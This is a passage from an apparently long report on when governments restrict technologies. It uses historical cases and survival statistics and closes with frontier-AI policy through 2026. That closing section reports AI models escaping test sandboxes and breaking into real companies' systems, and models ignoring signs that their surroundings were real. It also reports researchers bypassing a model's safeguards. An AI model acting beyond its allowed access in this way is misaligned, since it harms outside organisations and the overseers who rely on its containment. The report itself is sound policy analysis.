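- Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, objects to Gilens's decision to study only proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. This mixes proposals that the rich preferred, which were adopted more often, with proposals that the poor preferred. Within each set, more support went with a better chance of adoption, but combining the sets hides this for poorer people.

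Enns also finds that policy follows the general public even after allowing for business and other interest groups. This dispute over whose wishes move policy does not affect the 30% and 43%, which are simple frequencies. But those figures cover every kind of policy, including taxes and school funding. Gilens cites earlier research by Alan Monroe in which policy matched opinion better on issues that the public considered important. Public alarm makes an issue important to the public, so the rate after an alarm could be somewhat higher.

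Human cloning is a striking case against the importance of opinion, since Congress never passed a general ban on something that almost nobody defended.

### Protest

Protest might matter because it shows politicians how strongly people feel. In 2023 Harrison estimated how much protests changed the probability of the outcome in each of a series of decisions.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
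|---|---|
| Stronger British emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Europe's moratorium on new modified crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of the SPICE geoengineering test | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its Soviet nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden ending its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
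| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are Harrison's personal judgements, based on two to four hours of work on each case. He disclosed that he had taken part in several protests against AI and said he had tried to allow for this. He looked for cases where protest might have worked, so the list cannot show how often protest failed.

A forecaster cannot simply add these percentage points to a base rate. An effect of 40 points could be a rise from 10% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by nine, or from 30% to 70%, which multiplies them by about five. In Germany, the effect of the protests is also hard to separate from the effects of the accident that set them off and the Greens' success in state elections.

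### Standing authority

A regulator that already has the power to stop a product can act without waiting for a legislature. US regulators grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash. *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States* (Vogel, 2003) describes how the EPA used its powers under the chemicals law against CFCs in spray cans, a decision that affected nearly $3 billion worth of household products. Within three years, almost the whole US aerosol market had switched to other propellants. To ban asbestos, however, the EPA had to satisfy a demanding legal test, and it spent a decade on a ban that a court then struck down.

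The authority to approve products should also make regulators cautious about new ones. AI Impacts observed that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful, but get little credit for approving something good and hardly any criticism for refusing it. Withdrawing an existing product can draw more criticism, because its users notice. Vogel similarly notes that American law was stricter about approving new products than about restricting old ones, partly because voters can see what they lose when an old product is restricted.

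Regulators do not always use the authority they have, though. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had full authority over new reactors after Fukushima and approved four of them within about a year. Governments also do not always need existing authority to intervene, since Australia's Parliament passed its social media law in about a week.

### Substitutes and the size of the industry

A restriction is less of a burden if people can switch to something else. It may even benefit the manufacturer. According to Harrison, DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol because it hoped to profit from replacements for CFCs. But governments do not always restrict a technology that has a substitute. American farmers could have gone back to ordinary seed, and their government still left genetically modified crops on the market.

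Companies sometimes develop substitutes because they expect a restriction, as they did with many replacements for CFCs in refrigeration. A researcher who later records that a substitute existed may therefore mistake an effect of the restriction for its cause.

Large industries can resist restrictions by lobbying, threatening job losses and suing. CFCs provide good evidence that this resistance matters, because European countries had the same science but different economic stakes. Only Norway and Sweden banned CFCs in spray cans, and neither produced them, according to Vogel. The European Community, which had large producers, at first refused to act. In 1980, under American pressure, it agreed to cut CFC use in spray cans by 30% from its 1976 level. One British expert believed officials had chosen that target because industry could meet it easily. Gilens's data show a similar pattern across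 policy in general. With public opinion held neutral, the estimated chance of a policy change was 16% when five powerful interest groups strongly opposed it and none supported it, and 47% when groups were strongly in favour.

Industries do lose, sometimes badly. Harrison reports that Germany's 2010 decision to extend the lives of its reactors was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies, but the government reversed it within months. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. In Europe, Monsanto spent $5 million on a single advertising campaign that failed to win the public over.

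A technology's total value can also be a poor guide to how hard anyone will fight for it. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have made Covid-19 vaccines available over a month earlier, preventing thousands of deaths and adding billions of dollars or more in value. But it isn't clear that Pfizer and Moderna would have earned more by selling the same vaccines a little earlier. According to AI Impacts, this uncertainty about who stood to gain is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

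### Strategic rivalry

Governments hesitate to give up something that a rival will keep, as the five withdrawals from the landmine treaty showed. But the United States had reason to restrict CFCs whatever other countries did. By one estimate that Harrison cites, the United States by itself would have gained about $3.5 trillion from carrying out the Montreal Protocol, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion.

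Harrison concludes that rivalry does not always prevail, and cites Sweden and Kazakhstan. Sweden could have built a nuclear bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up the idea in 1968, after public opinion turned against it. In Kazakhstan, protests forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989. The country later gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited when the Soviet Union collapsed.

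Neither Sweden nor Kazakhstan is a strong counterexample. Swedish leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone and wanted the money for the welfare state, while the United States gave Kazakhstan financial and technical help to disarm. Sweden and Kazakhstan were also deciding about their own weapons, which is easier than stopping a private industry. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a better example because it bound two hostile superpowers, although they could still test underground.

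### Expert agreement

When experts agree that something is dangerous, officials find a restriction easier to justify and to defend in court. Scientists advising the EPA and the State Department helped persuade the US government to seek a strict treaty on CFCs, according to Harrison. AI Impacts argues that scientists have the most influence early on, when a field is small enough for a few respected people to set its norms. Climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold.

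Governments have also acted against expert advice. Three scientific committees of the European Union gave favourable opinions on a type of genetically modified maize in December 1996, and the EU authorised it the next month. Four member states blocked it anyway. In February 1997, France refused to let farmers grow the maize, but it allowed them to a year later, under a new government, although the science had not changed.

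Governments can also take years to act on a danger that is widely agreed on. Asbestos was killing about 2,000 people a year in France, according to a French government estimate that Vogel cites. France did not severely restrict it until 1996, well after seven other European countries had banned it.

### Why Europe and the United States diverged

Comparing two places that faced the same technologies can help identify causes of intervention other than the technology itself. Vogel argues that American health and environmental rules were often stricter than European ones until the mid-1980s, and that the positions then reversed. For example, the United States adopted a requirement for catalytic converters in new cars in 1970, and the European Community adopted one in 1989. Later, Europe restricted genetically modified crops, hormones in beef and certain plastic softeners in toys, while the United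 States did not.

Vogel offers three connected reasons for the change in Europe. The first is a series of scandals in which governments had wrongly reassured the public. These involved mad cow disease, asbestos and, in France, blood contaminated with HIV, which officials had let haemophiliacs receive. More than 1,000 of them died. The second reason is stronger political support for regulation, with Green parties in four national governments by 1999. The third is that new treaties gave the European Union more power over the environment and required it to aim for a high level of protection. The United States had no comparable scandals in the 1990s, and from 1995 Republicans sympathetic to business controlled at least one chamber of Congress for most of the period Vogel studied.

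The theory implies that a regulatory failure in one field can raise the chance of a restriction in another, as the mad cow scandal seems to have done for genetically modified crops.

Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, replied that there was no general reversal to explain. In the random sample of 100 risks that Hammitt and colleagues had scored, only five showed the pattern Vogel described, with the United States stricter at first and Europe stricter later. Vogel objected that his argument was about important risks caused by business. The same five made up only 6% of the about 80 risks in the sample that were caused by business. In their own case studies, Wiener and colleagues found that the United States had become stricter than Europe on tobacco, fine particles in the air and the risk of catching mad cow disease from donated blood.

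Both sides agree that Europe became stricter on genetically modified crops, beef hormones and chemicals, and Vogel's reasons may well explain those cases. But knowing that a government is European would be little help in predicting whether it would restrict a technology chosen at random. Wiener and colleagues attribute most differences to the particular crisis, institutions and people involved.

### Twelve alarms compared

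The table below covers six alarms that ended in a national or international restriction within ten years and six that did not. "Large losses" means a big industry or many users stood to lose from a restriction. The table omits public opinion because pollsters asked about these technologies in different ways, or not at all.

| Alarm | Focusing event | Dread or unfamiliar | Standing authority | Substitute | Large losses | Military rivalry | Experts agreed on danger |
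|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restricted** | | | | | | | |
| 737 MAX, US, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CFC spray cans, US, 1974 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nuclear power, Germany, 2011 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Modified crops, EU, 1996 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Social media for children, Australia, 2024 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
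| Atmospheric nuclear tests, three powers, 1954 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Not restricted** | | | | | | | |
| Nuclear power, US, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Modified crops, US, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human cloning, US, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mobile phones, US, 1993 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Violent video games, US, 1993 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
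| Autonomous weapons, US, 2015 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Only two features differed much between the groups in the expected direction. Substitutes existed in five of the six restricted cases and three of the six others, a likelihood ratio of 1.7, which would raise a base rate of 10% to 16%. Large losses were at stake in two of the restricted cases and four of the others, a ratio of 0.5, which would lower the same base rate to 5%. Focusing events were present in three of six cases in each group, and dread in five of six, so both have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not change the base rate.

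These numbers are too unreliable to use in a forecast. If someone labelled six of the twelve alarms "restricted" at random, substitutes would be at least this much more common in that group 27% of the time. Many of the entries are also debatable. The StarLink recall counts here as a focusing event for American crops, while mad cow disease does not count for European ones because it did not involve modified food. Reversing both decisions would make focusing events twice as common among the restricted cases. Anyone filling in such a table also knows how each case ended, and may be quicker to see an adequate substitute where a ban succeeded.

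Twelve cases are too few for a regression, the usual statistical tool for separating several causes. Seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways, and twelve cases cover at most twelve of them. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per feature, which here means at least 70 restrictions and 70 alarms without one. A regression on twelve cases could fit them perfectly and still be useless for predicting the next alarm. The cases are also not independent, since Germany and the United States were reacting to the same accident.

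The features are also correlated, a problem that more cases alone would not solve. Governments restricted all three technologies that had a substitute and small losses. They did not restrict mobile phones, which had no substitute and large losses. This fits the view that substitutes matter, but it fits equally well with the view that only the size of the losses matters. Only cases with a substitute or small losses, but not both, can separate these explanations. Governments restricted two of the five technologies with a substitute and large losses, and one of the three with no substitute and small losses, but these are far too few cases to tell.

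The two pairs of cases that share a technology are more informative than the totals. American and European crops differ in how much farmers already had at stake, which fits the economic explanation. German and American nuclear power differ in the table only in standing authority, and the United States, which had more of it, did not act. Something outside the table explains that difference, perhaps Germany's earlier phase-out plan or the strength of its Green party.

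## How long restrictions take to arrive and how long they last

The comparison of twelve alarms sorted them by whether a restriction came within ten years. Germany, which acted three days after the Fukushima accident, therefore counts the same as the three powers that took nine years to ban atmospheric nuclear tests. Anyone forecasting whether governments will restrict frontier AI by 2030 needs to know how long restrictions usually take to arrive, and whether one adopted in 2027 would still be in force in 2030.

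### Alarms with no restriction yet

Recent alarms, such as the one about mirror life, cannot be counted as cases where no ban followed, because a ban could still come, but leaving them out would discard evidence.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends and some of the patients are still alive. They draw a survival curve, which gives the share of cases in which the event has not yet happened at each point in time. The usual method comes from the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, who published it in 1958. At each time when a restriction occurred, let n be the number of alarms still under observation and unrestricted just before it, and d the number restricted at that time. Then

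share still unrestricted = (1 − d/n) multiplied over all such times so far.

An alarm that has not led to a restriction counts towards n until its observation period ends, then drops out without lowering the curve.

Here are ten alarms from earlier sections, followed to the end of 2025. A plus sign means that the wait is not over.

| Alarm and government | Dates | Years | n | Share still unrestricted |
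|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, US; nuclear power, Germany | 2019–2019; 2011–2011 | 0 | 10 | 8/10 = 80% |
| Mirror life, US | 2024– | 1+ | | 80% |
| Modified crops, EU | 1996–1998 | 2 | 7 | 80% × 6/7 = 69% |
| Human cloning, Britain | 1997–2001 | 4 | 6 | 69% × 5/6 = 57% |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, three powers | 1954–1963 | 9 | 5 | 57% × 4/5 = 46% |
| Autonomous weapons, US | 2015– | 10+ | | 46% |
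| CFCs, Montreal Protocol | 1974–1987 | 13 | 3 | 46% × 2/3 = 30% |
| Nuclear power, US | 2011– | 14+ | | 30% |
| Mobile phones, US | 1993– | 32+ | | 30% |

The estimated chance of a restriction within 13 years of an alarm is 70%. Scoring all four open cases as "never" would have given 60%, and dropping the two alarms less than 13 years old would have given 75%.

The curve also gives forecasts for alarms already under way. A new alarm in this group has a 43% chance of leading to a restriction within five years. One that has gone four years without a restriction has a 20% chance in the next five, because the share of alarms still without one falls only from 57% to 46% over that period.

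The ten cases are famous ones picked by hand, so none of these percentages is a base rate. Even if the cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% estimate would run from about 38% to 95%. The method also assumes that the open cases have the same prospects as the others had at the same age. If recent alarms mostly concern technologies that governments are reluctant to restrict, the estimate is too high.

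The right-hand end of such a curve is especially doubtful. Adding leaded petrol in the United States, where the restriction took 49 years to arrive, would bring the curve down to zero, as if every alarm ended in a restriction. This would happen because no other case had been followed for that long.

### Visible accidents and slow harms

The fastest restrictions, such as the grounding of the 737 MAX, followed events everyone could see. An accident has a date and identifiable victims, so an official who does nothing the following week has to explain why.

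Slow harms seldom create a moment like that. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898. The current US asbestos ban came in 2024, 126 years after that warning. The report's closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, found that effective action often came decades after a hazard was identified, and occasionally more than a century after. Animal tests gave an early sign in 1937 that PCBs were harmful, and the US Congress ordered restrictions on them in 1976.

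Governments could take years to act even when people were visibly ill. Japanese doctors identified Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, in 1956, and investigators traced it to a chemical factory's waste. According to the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the government neither stopped the pollution nor banned eating the contaminated fish. In 1968 the company itself abandoned the process that produced the waste, so a strict count would include no restriction on that process.

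These dates exaggerate how slowly governments respond to public alarm. The agency was looking for late responses, and it measured delays from the first credible scientific warning, which few people may have heard. When a delay lasted a century, part of that time passed before the public became alarmed. Leaded petrol is a better test of how quickly governments respond, because it alarmed the public almost at once.

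### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, General Motors' chief chemist, found that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped the premature ignition, or "knock", in the company's new engine. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, recounts that in 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, though nobody had taken any measurements.

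In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the lead additive for petrol began to hallucinate. Five died within about a week and another 35 had severe symptoms. Newspapers printed photographs of men in straitjackets, and New York banned the sale of leaded petrol.

The national government instead held a conference in May 1925, where industry and public health scientists argued for less than seven hours over who bore the burden of proof. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. The manufacturer voluntarily paused sales while a committee investigated.

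The committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to keep investigating. In 1926 the Public Health Service recommended a maximum concentration, and the manufacturer agreed to it. The government never did the research, and for the next forty years industry paid for all the studies of the additive. For most of that time, lead in petrol was hardly a public issue.

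Leaded gasoline became a public issue again in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that people carried far more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. Senate hearings followed in 1966. General Motors then turned against leaded gasoline because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which the company announced in 1970 that it would fit to meet new pollution limits.

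In December 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. Manufacturers got the rule set aside in court, but the EPA won on appeal in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol halved and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. A complete ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Other countries followed on their own schedules. New Zealand, for example, began its phase-down in 1986.

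New York acted within weeks of the deaths. The national government took 49 years to issue the 1973 rule and 72 years to ban lead in gasoline. The 1973 rule is a borderline restriction because it limited lead without banning it. Almost nobody was alarmed for forty of those years, which made up most of the delay. Measured from Patterson's paper, the 1973 rule took eight years, which is much less unusual beside the four years it took to ban CFCs in spray cans.

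The existence of a substitute did not shorten the delay before restrictions. In 1921 Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting on a blend of petrol and alcohol, and praised alcohol as a fuel. But by 1925 the company had invested money in lead, and it denied that any alternative existed.

### Does the chance fade or jump?

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall after an alarm. It describes an "issue-attention cycle" that begins when a dramatic event alarms people about a problem experts already knew of. At first, people are confident that someone can solve it. Their interest declines as they learn what a solution would cost and how many people benefit from things as they are, and another issue takes over. Downs added that agencies and programmes created at the peak often outlast the public's interest, so the cycle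 can leave behind a regulator with standing authority.

The Fukushima record fits a restriction rate that falls over time. Seven of 43 governments restricted nuclear power in the first two years after the accident, or about 8.5% a year. Of the other 36, three did so in the next eight years, or about 1% a year.

Fading attention is only one explanation for a hazard that falls over time. Suppose half of all alarms have a constant hazard of 20% a year and half a constant 1%, so the average starts at 10.5%. After ten years governments have restricted most of the first half, and the average among the remaining alarms is 3%, although no single alarm has become less likely to end in a restriction. Germany had a phase-out plan ready, so it may have been more likely to act than France from the start. If attention returns, it could restore a hazard that had faded, but it would do less where governments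 were always unlikely to act.

New events can clearly make a restriction more likely. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash, and governments that had stalled on CFCs signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone loss over Antarctica.

Three hypothetical alarms illustrate how this affects a forecast. In the third, there is a one in five chance of a new focusing event each year.

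| Yearly hazard | Chance in the first five years | Chance in the next five after two quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 5% | 23% | 23% |
| 10% at first, then halving every year | 18% | 5% |
| 1% in a quiet year, 20% in a year with a new event | 22% | 22% |

The three forecasts start out nearly the same. After two quiet years, a forecaster who believes attention fades should cut the estimate to 5%, while one who believes in jumps should not change it. The third forecast also depends mostly on whether an event happens. It rises to 34% if an event is certain in the first year, and falls to 5% if there will be none for five years.

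In most of these histories, the chance of restriction seems to jump after each event and then decline. For a technology whose accidents have yet to happen, a forecaster would do better to estimate the chance of an event separately from the chance that governments respond if one occurs.

### Why recent bans look short

Kelly claims in *The Futility of Prohibition* that bans have become shorter, based on a chart of how long each ban lasted against the year it began. The chart includes only bans that have ended, so a ban that began in 1990 could appear on a chart drawn in 2006 only if it had lasted 16 years or less, while a ban that began in 1700 could have lasted three centuries.

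Kelly may be right that bans have become shorter, but this chart can't show it. The chart leaves out bans still in force, so it would show a decline in average duration even if nothing had changed. If half of all bans in every era lasted ten years and half lasted a hundred, the bans that began in 1800 would average 55 years on the chart. Those from 1950 would average ten, because the hundred-year bans would still be in force.

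As with waiting times, the remedy is to include unfinished cases and count them for as long as they have lasted so far. The median duration is under two years for six restrictions from earlier sections that ended: Italy's order against ChatGPT (28 days), the Cambridge DNA moratorium (seven months), China's halt to reactor approvals (19 months), the 737 MAX grounding (20 months), the first US pause on pathogen research (three years) and Europe's moratorium on modified crops (nearly six years). Adding four that are still in force raises the median to between three and six years: the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, the US ban on CFCs in spray cans, Britain's ban on cloning babies and the US bar on pregnancies with edited embryos. These cases are also hand-picked, but leaving out unfinished restrictions makes durations look too short whichever cases are chosen.

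### The ban on supersonic flight over land

Charts of finished bans omit the 1973 US ban on civil supersonic flight over land. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves that reach the ground as a loud boom. The ban followed opinion surveys in which people objected to the noise, according to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026). It is a level 3 restriction because airlines could still fly supersonic over the ocean.

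The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that in 1973 the agency limited speed instead of noise because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom. The FAA said then that aircraft might one day fly supersonic without a boom reaching the ground, and it allowed test flights by special permission. Later attempts to update the rules for supersonic aircraft mostly concerned noise at airports. The FAA proposed new limits in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994. In 2021 it simplified applications for test flights but left the ban in place.

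On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The order gave the agency 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again*, so the repeal was due in early December. The FAA published a proposal on 30 June 2026, nearly seven months after that deadline. It would let aircraft exceed the speed of sound if the pressure of any boom stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface.

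The 1973 ban stands until the FAA makes its proposed rule final or a bill in Congress to make the same change becomes law. The public comment period on the proposal closed on 17 August 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) described the ban as still in effect on 25 August. The House of Representatives passed the bill in March, as its sponsor announced in *House Passes Nehls’ Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight* (2026), and a Senate committee approved it in July, according to *Rep. Troy E. Nehls Applauds U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce* (2026).

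The FAA now attributes the change to the supersonic flight ban to better technology and flight techniques. These can't fully explain the timing, because the agency still required special permission for every supersonic flight in 2021. A new president wanted the ban gone, and the bill's sponsor argued that the United States must not fall behind foreign rivals. For most of the preceding decades, few companies had a supersonic airliner to sell, so hardly anyone was losing money under the ban.

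### What ends a restriction

Some restrictions end because they expire. Baltimore let its facial recognition ban lapse, and most local pauses on data centres last a year or less. But temporary restrictions can last a long time if they are renewed, as Congress has done with its yearly bar on edited embryos for more than a decade. Supporters of a temporary ban must win a vote to keep it, whereas a permanent ban stays in place until opponents win a vote or finish a long rulemaking to remove it.

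Other restrictions end when a company fixes the problem or new evidence emerges. Boeing rewrote its software, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handled Italians' data, and scientists showed that the standard laboratory bacterium was safer than they had feared. Product suspensions usually end this way, because the regulator has typically said what the company must fix.

Changes of government and economic need are harder to separate as reasons for lifting a restriction. South Korea dropped its nuclear phase-out in 2022, after a new government took office and in the same year that the war in Ukraine drove up gas prices. Often a new government lifts a restriction because keeping it has become more expensive. In the case of the landmine treaty, the drawback was military. A restriction with few drawbacks, such as a ban on aircraft nobody is building, can outlast many governments.

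For a forecaster, this makes "adopted by 2030" and "in force at the end of 2030" different questions. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of adopting a restriction in the five years to the end of 2030, with a constant hazard, and the restriction would last 20 months, like the grounding of the 737 MAX. It would still be in force at the end of 2030 only if it were adopted in the last 20 months, and the chance of that is about 6%. If the restriction would instead last as long as the supersonic ban, both probabilities are 20%.

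## How governments have responded to alarm about frontier AI

The case of frontier AI is still unfolding. Alarm became widespread in March 2023, about 3.7 years before December 2026, when the evidence here ends. No government halted the training of frontier models in that time, but in June 2026 a US government order led to two of the most capable models being withdrawn for 19 days.

### The alarms

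On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

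In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, this time for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would have no fixed end date. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported developing it. Signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

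Polls have found support for a pause since April 2023. That month, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults and estimated that 51% would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov polls the same month put support at 58% to 61%, depending on the wording. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 US adults. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, according to a comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The September 2026 poll that Ibrahim discussed found that half of US adults favoured pausing advanced AI.

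These questions differ too much to show a trend, but the answers don't suggest that support for a pause has grown much since 2023. They are also weak evidence that a pause is coming, because most of the changes that narrow majorities favoured in Gilens's data did not happen within four years.

The next alarm was about Mythos, a model that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced in April 2026. It could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic chose to give it only to selected partners so that they could repair their systems first. In June, intelligence agencies jointly warned about attacks using frontier AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

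Then several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. On 21 July OpenAI reported that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Anthropic searched its records and found three similar cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had been practising cyberattacks in an environment run by another company. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they entered the systems of three organisations. The models ran without their usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests. In September Anthropic judged that the models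 had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real. It agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate independently.

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. This time the testers had given the model access deliberately, not through a configuration mistake, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own in September. Its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed that case, and a wider search of 481 million found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three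 companies* (2026).

These incidents fit the definition of a focusing event, except that the harm was small. Some officials and technology leaders renewed their calls for curbs on AI. After more unintended actions by Claude, some on US government websites, Anthropic voluntarily suspended live internet access in all its internal tests that October.

### What the laws require

Most binding rules on frontier models require companies to disclose information. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report any training run above 10^26 computing operations and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes another order from that month telling officials to end the measures Biden had adopted.

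The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, summarise the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duty to reduce risks is a condition of selling in Europe, which puts the Act closer to level 2 than to level 1. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can therefore already impose a level 4 restriction, though only within the EU market.

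Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The James Madison Institute, a US think tank that opposes heavy regulation, describes this as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may say. The rules exempt research and models that the public cannot use. Their main purpose is to control what chatbots tell people, so it is doubtful that they were a response to alarm about dangerous capabilities.

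| Rule | Main requirements | Power to stop a release | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023–2025 | Report large training runs and test results | None | 1 |
| China's interim measures, from 2023 | Assessment and registration before public release | Regulators can refuse | 2 |
| EU AI Act, from 2025 | Documentation; risk reduction for the most powerful models | Commission can require withdrawal | 2 |
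| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | None | 1 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None | 1 |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | None | 1 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state requirements. None of the six rules explicitly lets officials stop a company from training a model.

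Lawmakers in California and New York tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature included a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had the prohibition removed before signing the act. Both states ended up with level 1 laws instead of the level 3 laws first proposed.

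Even California's duty to report critical incidents is narrow. The state's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the break-ins of 2026 probably did not qualify. After the break-ins, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said voluntary reporting had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting and defined government powers to respond.

The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump set up a task force to challenge them in court and made some federal funding conditional on states not having "onerous" AI laws, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

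### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Mythos changed the Trump administration's approach. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May 2026 that included a 90-day government review of new models. R&D World reports that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to argue that the review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China.

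The order Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was milder. Companies could volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other partners. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a system without a new law or an existing statutory power.

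Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released both, as versions of its newest model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected partners. Before the ban, researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

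In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that no company could release a new frontier model if the government applied this standard to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

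The department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models. Users regained access to Fable on 1 July.

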